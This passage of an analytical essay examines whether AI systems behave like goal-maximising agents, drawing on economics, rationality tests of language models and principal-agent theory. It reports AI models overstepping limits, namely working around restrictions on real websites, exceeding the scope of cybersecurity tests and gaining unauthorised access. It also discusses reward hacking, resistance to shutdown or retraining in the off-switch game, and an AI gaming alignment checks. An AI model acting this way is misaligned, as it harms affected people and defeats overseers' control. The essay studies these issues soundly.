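In an earlier essay, Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation. An organism's fitness depends on its whole body, genes and environment, so biologists can't define it that way, but they still need the concept.

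Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought rationality was closer to evolutionary fitness, but that this didn't matter much. He argued that the theory of evolution is valuable even though fitness is hard to define precisely, so AI researchers should want a similar theory of rational agents. Rohin Shah replied that this depends on how much they hope to build on such a theory.

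Shah observed that people make complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python doesn't have to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the answer is practically always right. A search engine depends on many such layers. An imprecise theory can support conclusions close to it, for example that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective because resistant bacteria survive. Further away, the errors build up. If each layer works independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold falls as follows:

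| Reliability of each layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

Demski pointed out that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that confidence doesn't always require an accurate model. Computer security experts don't usually need to predict exactly what attackers will do, and instead look for an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. He doubted that anyone could state them with confidence by starting from a theory of ideal agents and applying it first to machine learning and then to AGI. Demski agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

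Another participant objected that people can build on unreliable parts if they know how unreliable those parts are. Computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because the design allows for it. Shah agreed that knowing the size of the errors would help, but did not expect a theory of rationality to provide useful limits on them. Theories of how deep learning generalizes to new data mostly didn't provide such limits.

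Shah was discussing how to build safe AI, but his point also applies to chains of predictions. The prediction that an AGI with a long task will have a reason to keep running follows almost directly from the theory. The prediction that AGI will kill everyone requires much more, since the AGI must also act on that reason, find an opportunity, overcome whatever people do to stop it, and have goals whose pursuit is fatal to humans. An imprecise theory could be a fair guide to the first prediction but a poor guide to the second. Shah conceded that such a theory is more valuable if people have to get AGI right the first time, because they would have fewer chances to learn from experiments.

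Ngo has since changed part of his position, dramatically by his own account, and now roughly endorses the view he once criticised, that intelligence can have a theory as precise as those in physics. But he does not think expected-utility theory is the final version. Commenting on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he argued that the anomalies and limitations of expected-utility theory suggest a much better theory is yet to be found. Another commenter saw no reason to expect one elegant theory for agents with limited computing power, and thought different models might suit different aspects of their behaviour.

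### Clean stories and messy systems

In his essay, Amodei criticises an argument similar to Jessica Taylor's in the previous section. According to this argument, an AI trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them, and it will eventually do so at humanity's expense. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that its supporters mistake for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

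Amodei singled out the assumption that an AI has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that a language model instead picks up many humanlike motivations and personalities from the vast amount of human writing it first learns from. He believes that later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work that out from a goal.

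Amodei expects training to produce many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and some destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or believe that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, rather than to achieve some further goal. He thinks dropping the simple model's assumptions should make us less worried about the particular outcome it predicts and more worried about behaviour that nobody has predicted.

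Amodei's version needs fewer assumptions, as he intended, but it is harder to test. He stressed that it needs no specific account of how things would go wrong, so almost any strange behaviour would fit it. By the standard Ngo applied to Yudkowsky, Amodei's position is more a sensible warning than a theory.

One critic replied that the usefulness of power is a well-supported fact about economics, markets, biology and computer security. This fact may not help predict what current AI systems do, but the critic thought that was because they are not yet very powerful. The critic argued that any AI strong enough to do what people really want would tend to seek power in some form, and that if one developer built a strong system without this tendency, another could build a stronger system with it.

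Unless this reply specifies how powerful a system must be before the prediction applies, no failure could count against it. Its evidence from economics and biology also comes largely from competition, which removes firms and organisms that use resources badly. The point about rival developers fits that evidence well. It predicts which systems will win out if many people build them, and it depends on Alchian's conditions that somebody builds the power-seeking system and that the others lose ground to it. That argument gives much less reason to expect any one AGI to seek power.

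Another commenter defended Amodei by distinguishing two ways an AI might write software. One AI searches for the actions that would make the software most likely to get written, which include taking over the world. The other has "shaped" cognition, meaning that training has given it the habit of doing the things that produce good code. It may understand the argument for taking over the world without acting on it, as a person can with an argument they find logical. The commenter thought that current language models mostly work in the second way and that an AGI built from them might too, but didn't consider this reasoning strong enough to justify the risk of building one.

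The critic answered that the way a particular AI happens to think is beside the point, because reasoning from consequences is so powerful in general. But the difference matters for a forecast, and it can be tested. The two accounts suggest different results when something changes for an AI that writes software:

| Change | If it reasons from consequences | If training has shaped its habits |
|---|---|---|
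| More computing power would help with the task | It tries harder to get more | It behaves much as before |
| A rule blocks its usual method | It looks for another way to the same result | It does so only if training rewarded workarounds |
| Developers remove stories about power-hungry AI from its training text | It seeks power about as much as before | It may seek power less |

The middle row is Yudkowsky's example of the regulation, applied to a machine. As with the salt tax, each row predicts only a direction. The two accounts could both be partly right, since people use both kinds of thinking. Nobody could reach the Moon without working out which steps would lead there, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, while novices try to reason it out. If an AGI is similar, the expected-utility model will predict its behaviour better on unfamiliar problems than on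 tasks it has practised many times.

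## Do present AI systems choose like the agents in the model?

Economists have checked for decades whether a person's choices contradict each other, and since 2023 they have given language models the same tests. The models often pass when a question has a familiar form, but do worse when somebody rewords it.

### Checking choices for contradictions

Economists can't observe a person's utility function, so they infer preferences from what the person buys, a method called revealed preference. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes on each of two days, and the prices change overnight.

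| Day | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 100 | 80 |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought the day 2 basket and had 20 points left, so they seem to prefer the day 1 basket. On day 2 they seem to prefer the day 2 basket. No utility function that values more of both foods fits these two choices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices fits some utility function exactly when it contains no such contradiction, either between two choices or through a longer chain of them.

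Afriat also devised a score for how serious the contradictions are. The shopper scores 0.80, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore any alternative basket that costs at least 80% of the budget. Choices without contradictions score 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the score can also equal 1 despite a contradiction if an alternative basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one.

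*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each trial, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at random prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 trials for each pair and also tested 347 people.

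They then changed the format in two ways. In one version, the instructions gave the price of a unit in points instead of the number of units a point would buy. In the other, the model had to pick from a list of 11 affordable baskets.

| Average score | People, usual format | GPT, usual format | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
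| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the usual format, the model chose more consistently than people. Changing the wording while keeping the budgets the same removed much of that consistency, and reduced people's consistency by a smaller amount. When the prices were reworded, the model's purchases of risky assets hardly responded to them, and it tended to give more to whichever person had become more expensive to pay.

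The test is stricter than checking whether demand slopes down, a check that Becker's random shoppers could pass. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers, 99.9% of them contradicted themselves. But a program can get a perfect score just by always spending 50 points on each good, because it then acts as if it were maximising the product of the two quantities. Using only two goods also makes the test easier, since some circular preferences can arise only with three or more.

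### Newer models, one condition at a time

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models publicly available in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemma 4. The models chose between imaginary investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

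Every AI model reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their choices were also close to transitive, with scores from 0.857 to 1. But when the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models strongly favoured one position on the list. This does no harm by itself, since either answer gives the same investment. It matters more that adding a third option, clearly worse than one of the original two, shifted the odds between those two. The chess robot described earlier would not change its preference between two moves because a worse third move was added.

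Buchanan and Foster found that these oddities mostly change how strongly a model prefers one option to another, and seldom which one it prefers. That conclusion depends partly on how they processed the answers. They asked each question with the options in both orders and removed the effect of position before checking transitivity. The high scores therefore describe the corrected choices, while someone who asks only once gets an uncorrected one.

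All 12 models were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another has an expected return of 4% with a standard deviation of 10%. According to the study's estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would prefer the first and Ministral 3 the second. A forecaster who knew only that both models roughly maximise some objective could not predict which investment either would choose.

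### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Budget tests cover a narrow range of goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time.

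A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility and a random spread around it. If the parrot's average is 1 higher than another outcome's, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted function predicts that the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. The researchers then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices.

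The predictions were more accurate for models that did better on a standard test of general knowledge. These models also had fewer circular preferences. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. Their utility for a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

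The models did not always act on these rankings when they answered in their own words. One question asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but far below the 100% expected of the theory's perfect maximiser.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models, and that some of the values were disturbing. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. The estimate comes from many choices between outcomes, so it depends heavily on whether a single utility function describes the model.

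### Reasons to doubt a single ranking

To reduce the effect of order, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This is sensible, but it can hide a lack of preferences, because a model that always answers "A" would appear indifferent between every pair of outcomes. More generally, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the method treats any remaining inconsistency as random variation around a stable preference.

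Earlier attempts to measure the values of language models give reason for caution. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* lists studies in which models' answers to political and personality questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. The surveys rely on three assumptions: that the result doesn't depend on the survey's design, that a model's views on a few issues predict its views on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. Khan and co-authors tested all three and judged the surveys unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the results of budget tests also vary with the prompt, the model, its version and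 the subject.

Even after researchers control for these effects, one ranking may not be enough to predict a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models compare populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, and varied the order, wording and labels of the options. Several rankings predicted the models' answers better than one.

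If a model picked one of Alice, Bob and Carol's three rankings at random for each choice, it would choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X, although each ranking is consistent. Having several rankings would also fit Amodei's view that language models pick up many motivations from human writing.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged *Utility Engineering* more directly. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should nearly always prefer an improved version of A to B. For each of 100 of the original outcomes, they made a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. In an invented example, the least attractive version might be a new drug that relieves pain for an hour, and the most attractive a drug that cures the disease. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

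A consistent model should choose the drug at least as often when the drug improves. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition across all seven versions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest one was less consistent than the mid-sized one in both columns. This conflicts with the claim that consistency grows with capability.

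The test is deliberately strict. A single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, and with 20 answers per comparison, one different answer moves the result by five percentage points. So the 58.6% doesn't mean that the other 41.4% of the model's preferences are nonsense. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements, because a flat line never dips.

The two studies may disagree partly because they use different kinds of outcomes. Randomly chosen outcomes, such as a parrot and a change in property law, are often far apart in value, and when three outcomes are far apart, some randomness in the answers will almost never produce a cycle. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so the same randomness easily reverses their order. If so, both studies could be right, because the models could have a rough ranking of very different outcomes but distinguish poorly between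 similar ones.

### Preferences without effort

Choosing an outcome takes a model no effort, but an expected-utility maximiser should also work harder for outcomes it values more, if harder work makes them more likely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

The researchers first fitted utilities with the method from *Utility Engineering*, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at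 stake.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also took some account of the prize, because their work got worse when the prize would fund something harmful.

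A simple explanation is that training has taught the models to respond to requests for effort and to avoid helping with harm, but not to work for whatever they would pick in a forced choice. If the models had instead not believed that the sponsor existed, they would have had no reason to work for the prizes, but the harmful prizes should have made no difference either. A forecaster who took the fitted utilities to be a model's goals would have wrongly expected better essays for better prizes.

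### Systematic and random errors

An agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. If the chess robot's goal is to win at draughts, it will keep playing draughts moves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study how AI fails. It splits errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

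Suppose three systems each answer a question twice, and the correct answer is 100.

| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a predictable direction. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent measure based on the probability a model assigns to each answer.

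The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

On questions where the models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error was random. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but a larger share of their error was random. The random share was also larger on programming tasks that took more actions.

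Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

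Hägele and colleagues inferred that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One problem with this inference is that error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. Suppose a better model cuts its squared bias from 100 to 10 and its variance from 50 to 20. Its error falls from 150 to 30 and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%.

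The tasks also had known correct answers, so they measured skill at least as much as goals. Varied mistakes don't rule out a goal, since a chess player can blunder differently in every game and still want to win. Bias is also ambiguous, because a model can repeat the same mistake about chemistry without having any goal related to chemistry. On open-ended safety questions, which had no correct answer, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.

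Hägele and colleagues also say they don't think developers had trained the models towards the wrong objective for these tasks, so their experiments don't cover the case that worries people most. If developers did set the wrong objective, better models would pursue it more accurately, and the resulting bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrank.

Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 20 and variance is 80, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 5, and variance's share of the total error falls from 80% to 20%. A company that checks its AI's work by running many copies would be left mostly with systematic errors. But the researchers say an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because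 it can't take back an action and try again.

The result on reasoning does not necessarily contradict the ladder study, in which reasoning made choices more consistent. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Letting a model think more seems to help a little, whereas an unusually long train of thought may be a sign that the task is hard for it.

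### Getting around restrictions

Instrumental behaviour is when a system does something nobody asked for because it helps with a task. Records of AI agents at work are better evidence about it than exam questions and imaginary prizes, which present a model with few obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In most of these cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

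This looks like Yudkowsky's example of the regulation, and we would expect it of an AI that reasons from consequences. But developers train these systems by rewarding finished tasks, and a model that gave up at every obstacle would have finished fewer. Training could have taught the system a habit of looking for workarounds, which it then applied where it shouldn't have.

More serious incidents show how much the behaviour varies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. We might expect a more uniform result if the model had always worked out the most effective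 way to finish the task, but some runs may never have reached a point where exceeding the scope would have helped.

In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding them, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The search first picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about how often models get around restrictions in other ways. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it was in a simulation. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser acts on its beliefs, so an observer who doesn't know those beliefs can easily misjudge its goals.

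Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the summer's incidents partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the AI models: motivated reasoning (finding reasons for a conclusion one already favours) and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The willingness to do harm sounds like goal pursuit, but motivated reasoning sounds more like a person making excuses than like the theory's calculating agent.

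Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. A model that gets around an obstacle it has never met has to work out what a new method would achieve, which is hard to explain by habit alone. But if models had a general desire for certain outcomes, it would be hard to explain why those in Zhou and Ackerman's study ignored the prizes they preferred. The evidence best fits systems that reason about consequences within a task, while training determines which tasks they take up and how far they will go to complete them.

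Researchers could test this by placing the same restriction in two tasks, where getting around it helps with only one. A model pursuing the task should get around the restriction only where that helps, while a model that has learned to defeat restrictions should do so in both tasks.

### Consistency, stability and breadth

People who ask whether AI has goals often conflate three properties: consistency, stability and breadth. Choices are consistent if a single ranking explains them. Goals are stable if the ranking stays the same across contexts and over time. They are broad if they extend beyond the current task. A person who followed one ranking on Monday and a different one on Tuesday would be consistent each day but not stable. Google Maps is consistent and stable but not broad, because its goals don't extend beyond the route.

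Evidence for growing consistency is the strongest of the three, though still disputed. Large models seem to rank very different outcomes in a fairly clear order, and reasoning helps with finer comparisons. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove inconsistencies, since customers won't want a purchasing agent that changes its choice when a seller reorders a list. More capable systems will probably be more consistent on questions like these, but the GPT-5.4 results give reason to doubt that size alone will make them so.

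We know much less about whether these preferences are stable. Rewording a question changes many answers, and developers can change preferences on purpose. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched their target. Mazeika and colleagues similarly shifted a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Omohundro predicted that an advanced system would resist such changes. Larger models in *Utility Engineering* gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, but they were only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that models actively resist retraining. Since models didn't write better essays for prizes they preferred, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a model that says it dislikes retraining would resist it.

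In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals but would sometimes misbehave to complete a task. Its researchers have also reported simulations in which models followed motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. These cases show that motives beyond the task can appear, but not how common such motives are, because the researchers looked for them deliberately.

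Even a goal limited to one long task is enough to support the forecast that an AGI will resist being switched off, as in the earlier example of the two machines. But that goal has to stay stable until the task is done.

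## What do models of hired agents predict about AI given a task?

An AI can pursue its task steadily and still do the wrong thing, because the task its developers trained it on may not be quite what they wanted. Economists have studied the same problem in people since the 1970s. In a principal-agent model, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims or information differ from its own, as when a homeowner hires a builder but can't watch all the work. The economist specifies what each side wants and what the principal can observe, then works out what the agent will do under a given contract.

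In the simplest version of the model, the agent dislikes work and the principal can't see how hard the agent works, so the principal has to pay for results. That version may not apply to AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that designers can in principle choose an AI's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. But other versions predict trouble even from an agent that enjoys its work.

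### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied an agent who has several tasks, works willingly up to some limit and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

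Suppose a teacher willingly does 10 units of work a week. Doing more tires her and doing less bores her, and either lowers her utility by half the square of the difference from 10. On a fixed wage she does 10 units. She doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows the school's wishes and spends 5 on test skills and 5 on creative thinking.

The school then starts paying her 2 for each unit of work she spends on test skills. She works more until the pay no longer makes up for the effort of another unit, which happens at a total of 12. She spends all 12 on test skills, because a unit of creative thinking is just as tiring and earns nothing. If students need both kinds of teaching, so that the value of their education is the smaller of the two amounts, it falls from 5 to 0 even though she is working harder.

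| Teacher's situation | Test skills | Creative thinking | Value to students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 per unit of test skills | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 per unit of either, if the school could measure both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 per unit of test skills, with separate effort for each task | 7 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the teacher has 5 units of willing effort for each task and can't move effort between them. The reward then does no harm, so it is a critical assumption that the tasks compete for the same effort.

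Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential and draws on the same effort as the measured one, a fixed wage is better than any payment proportional to measured performance, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. They thought this might explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledged that remodelling contracts might also omit them because homeowners often change the design halfway through. The model also fits research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure.

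Developers who train an AI to write software are in a similar position to the school. They can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether other programmers will find it easy to maintain. The model predicts that stronger rewards for passing tests will make programs harder to maintain if the two aims compete for something scarce, such as the AI's time on each task.

Training on one task can also change a model's behavior on another, even when the two don't compete for effort. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write security flaws into code. The model then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. A shortage of effort can't explain that change. Good habits might spread between tasks in the same way.

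The fixed wage has no exact counterpart in AI either. The teacher is already willing to do both tasks, but a new neural network does nothing useful until somebody trains it. A language model is closer to the teacher because it picks up habits from human writing before developers reward it for anything. Leaving those habits alone where developers have no good measure of performance would be the nearest thing to a fixed wage.

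### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that developers specify for an AI to a contract. A complete contract would set out what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance, but people can hardly ever write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts.

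Developers leave gaps in rewards for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, the AI learned to score highly by circling a few targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for rewards that work tolerably well despite the gaps. They suggest, for example, that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, because a strong one might outweigh the much less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers.

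Human contracts also rely on incentives and norms outside the contract. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because the firm could charge for the breakage, other employers might hear about it, and most people would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

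This example is dated, since today's language models have learned from a great deal of human writing and would probably predict that nobody wants the vase broken. But knowing about a norm is different from having a reason to follow it. In most of the incidents on real websites that Anthropic reported, the model met a restriction and went around it. A human contractor who did that would risk a lawsuit and a bad reputation, while an AI's restraint depends mainly on its training.

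### Pursuing part of a goal too far

Gaps in an AI's goal might not matter much if an AI given most of the goal delivered most of its value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete goal leaves people worse off than before. In the paper's example, a company's system ranks posts for users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is their sum. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The company tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

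If the system starts from a ranking that favours diversity and well-being, and none of the amounts can fall below zero, it might go through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

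The measured goal rises throughout, so a company that watched only that number would see steady progress. The true value rises at first and then falls. Gaining the last 1% of the measured goal reduces the true value by almost 12%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles down, everything its goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the system could still take a little more from diversity, say, and turn it into revenue. They also prove that the true value can fall as low as we like, given some further conditions:

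- The things people care about compete for limited resources, so increasing one of them forever means reducing another forever.
- Beyond some point, people lose more from this trade than they gain.
- At least one thing that the goal leaves out can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.
- The system pursues the measured goal as far as it can, and nobody changes that goal.

The loss in the table is modest because nothing can fall below zero. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster would have to name something that the goal leaves out and whose loss would be far worse, such as human life.

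The conclusion also changes if people can replace the system's goal while it is running. As long as the system doesn't waste resources, they can keep improving matters by telling it to pursue whatever they currently care about most, and stop it when no further trade helps. In the table, they would stop it midway. For this to work, the system must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must let them change its instructions, which Omohundro's chess robot would resist.

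### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. Unlike the chess robot, this robot aims for whatever the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

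Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

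If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and waiting is worth only 1.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
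| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a more confident robot needs a more reliable human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. Deferring less is sometimes desirable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

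The most important assumption is that the robot aims at what the human wants. The game doesn't show how to build such a robot, and the chess robot would learn nothing about winning at chess from a human reaching for the switch. Yudkowsky objected that even a robot that aims at what people want will stop being uncertain once it has learned all it can from them. It will then have nothing more to learn from their approval, and if it has learned the wrong thing, it will act on its mistake. In 2017 the researcher Ryan Carey showed that programming errors in the set of human preferences a robot considers possible can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

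The game also leaves out some practical difficulties. If waiting reduced the payoff by 1, for example because of the delay, the robot in the first row would wait only if e was below 0.3. The robot in the game also can't influence what the human knows. If it could, a robot whose aims differed slightly from the human's might describe a bad action as good, though one that shared the human's aims would have no reason to mislead them.

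Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest using this difference in aims to test alignment. A badly aligned AI loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, because people are more likely to replace its preferred action with one it values much less. An AI's willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of good alignment, just as a degree can be a sign of ability if able people find it easier to get one. They point out that an AI could cheat by asking only about matters on which it expects people to agree with it.

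### Do more capable agents do more damage?

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which AI improves what people can measure faster than what they can't. For example, it might reduce reported crime more than actual crime. As AI takes over more decisions, measured goals gradually come to guide society. Christiano also worried that some AI systems would seek influence for its own sake and become too entrenched to remove.

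Robin Hanson replied that economists had found nothing to support such a dramatic failure of agency. Agents in economic models often earn more than the minimum they would accept, and economists call the difference agency rent. But the models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses to their principals are still usually limited. Hanson imagined a child who inherits a kingdom and has to hire people to run it. He thought it far from obvious that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off, and suspected the opposite.

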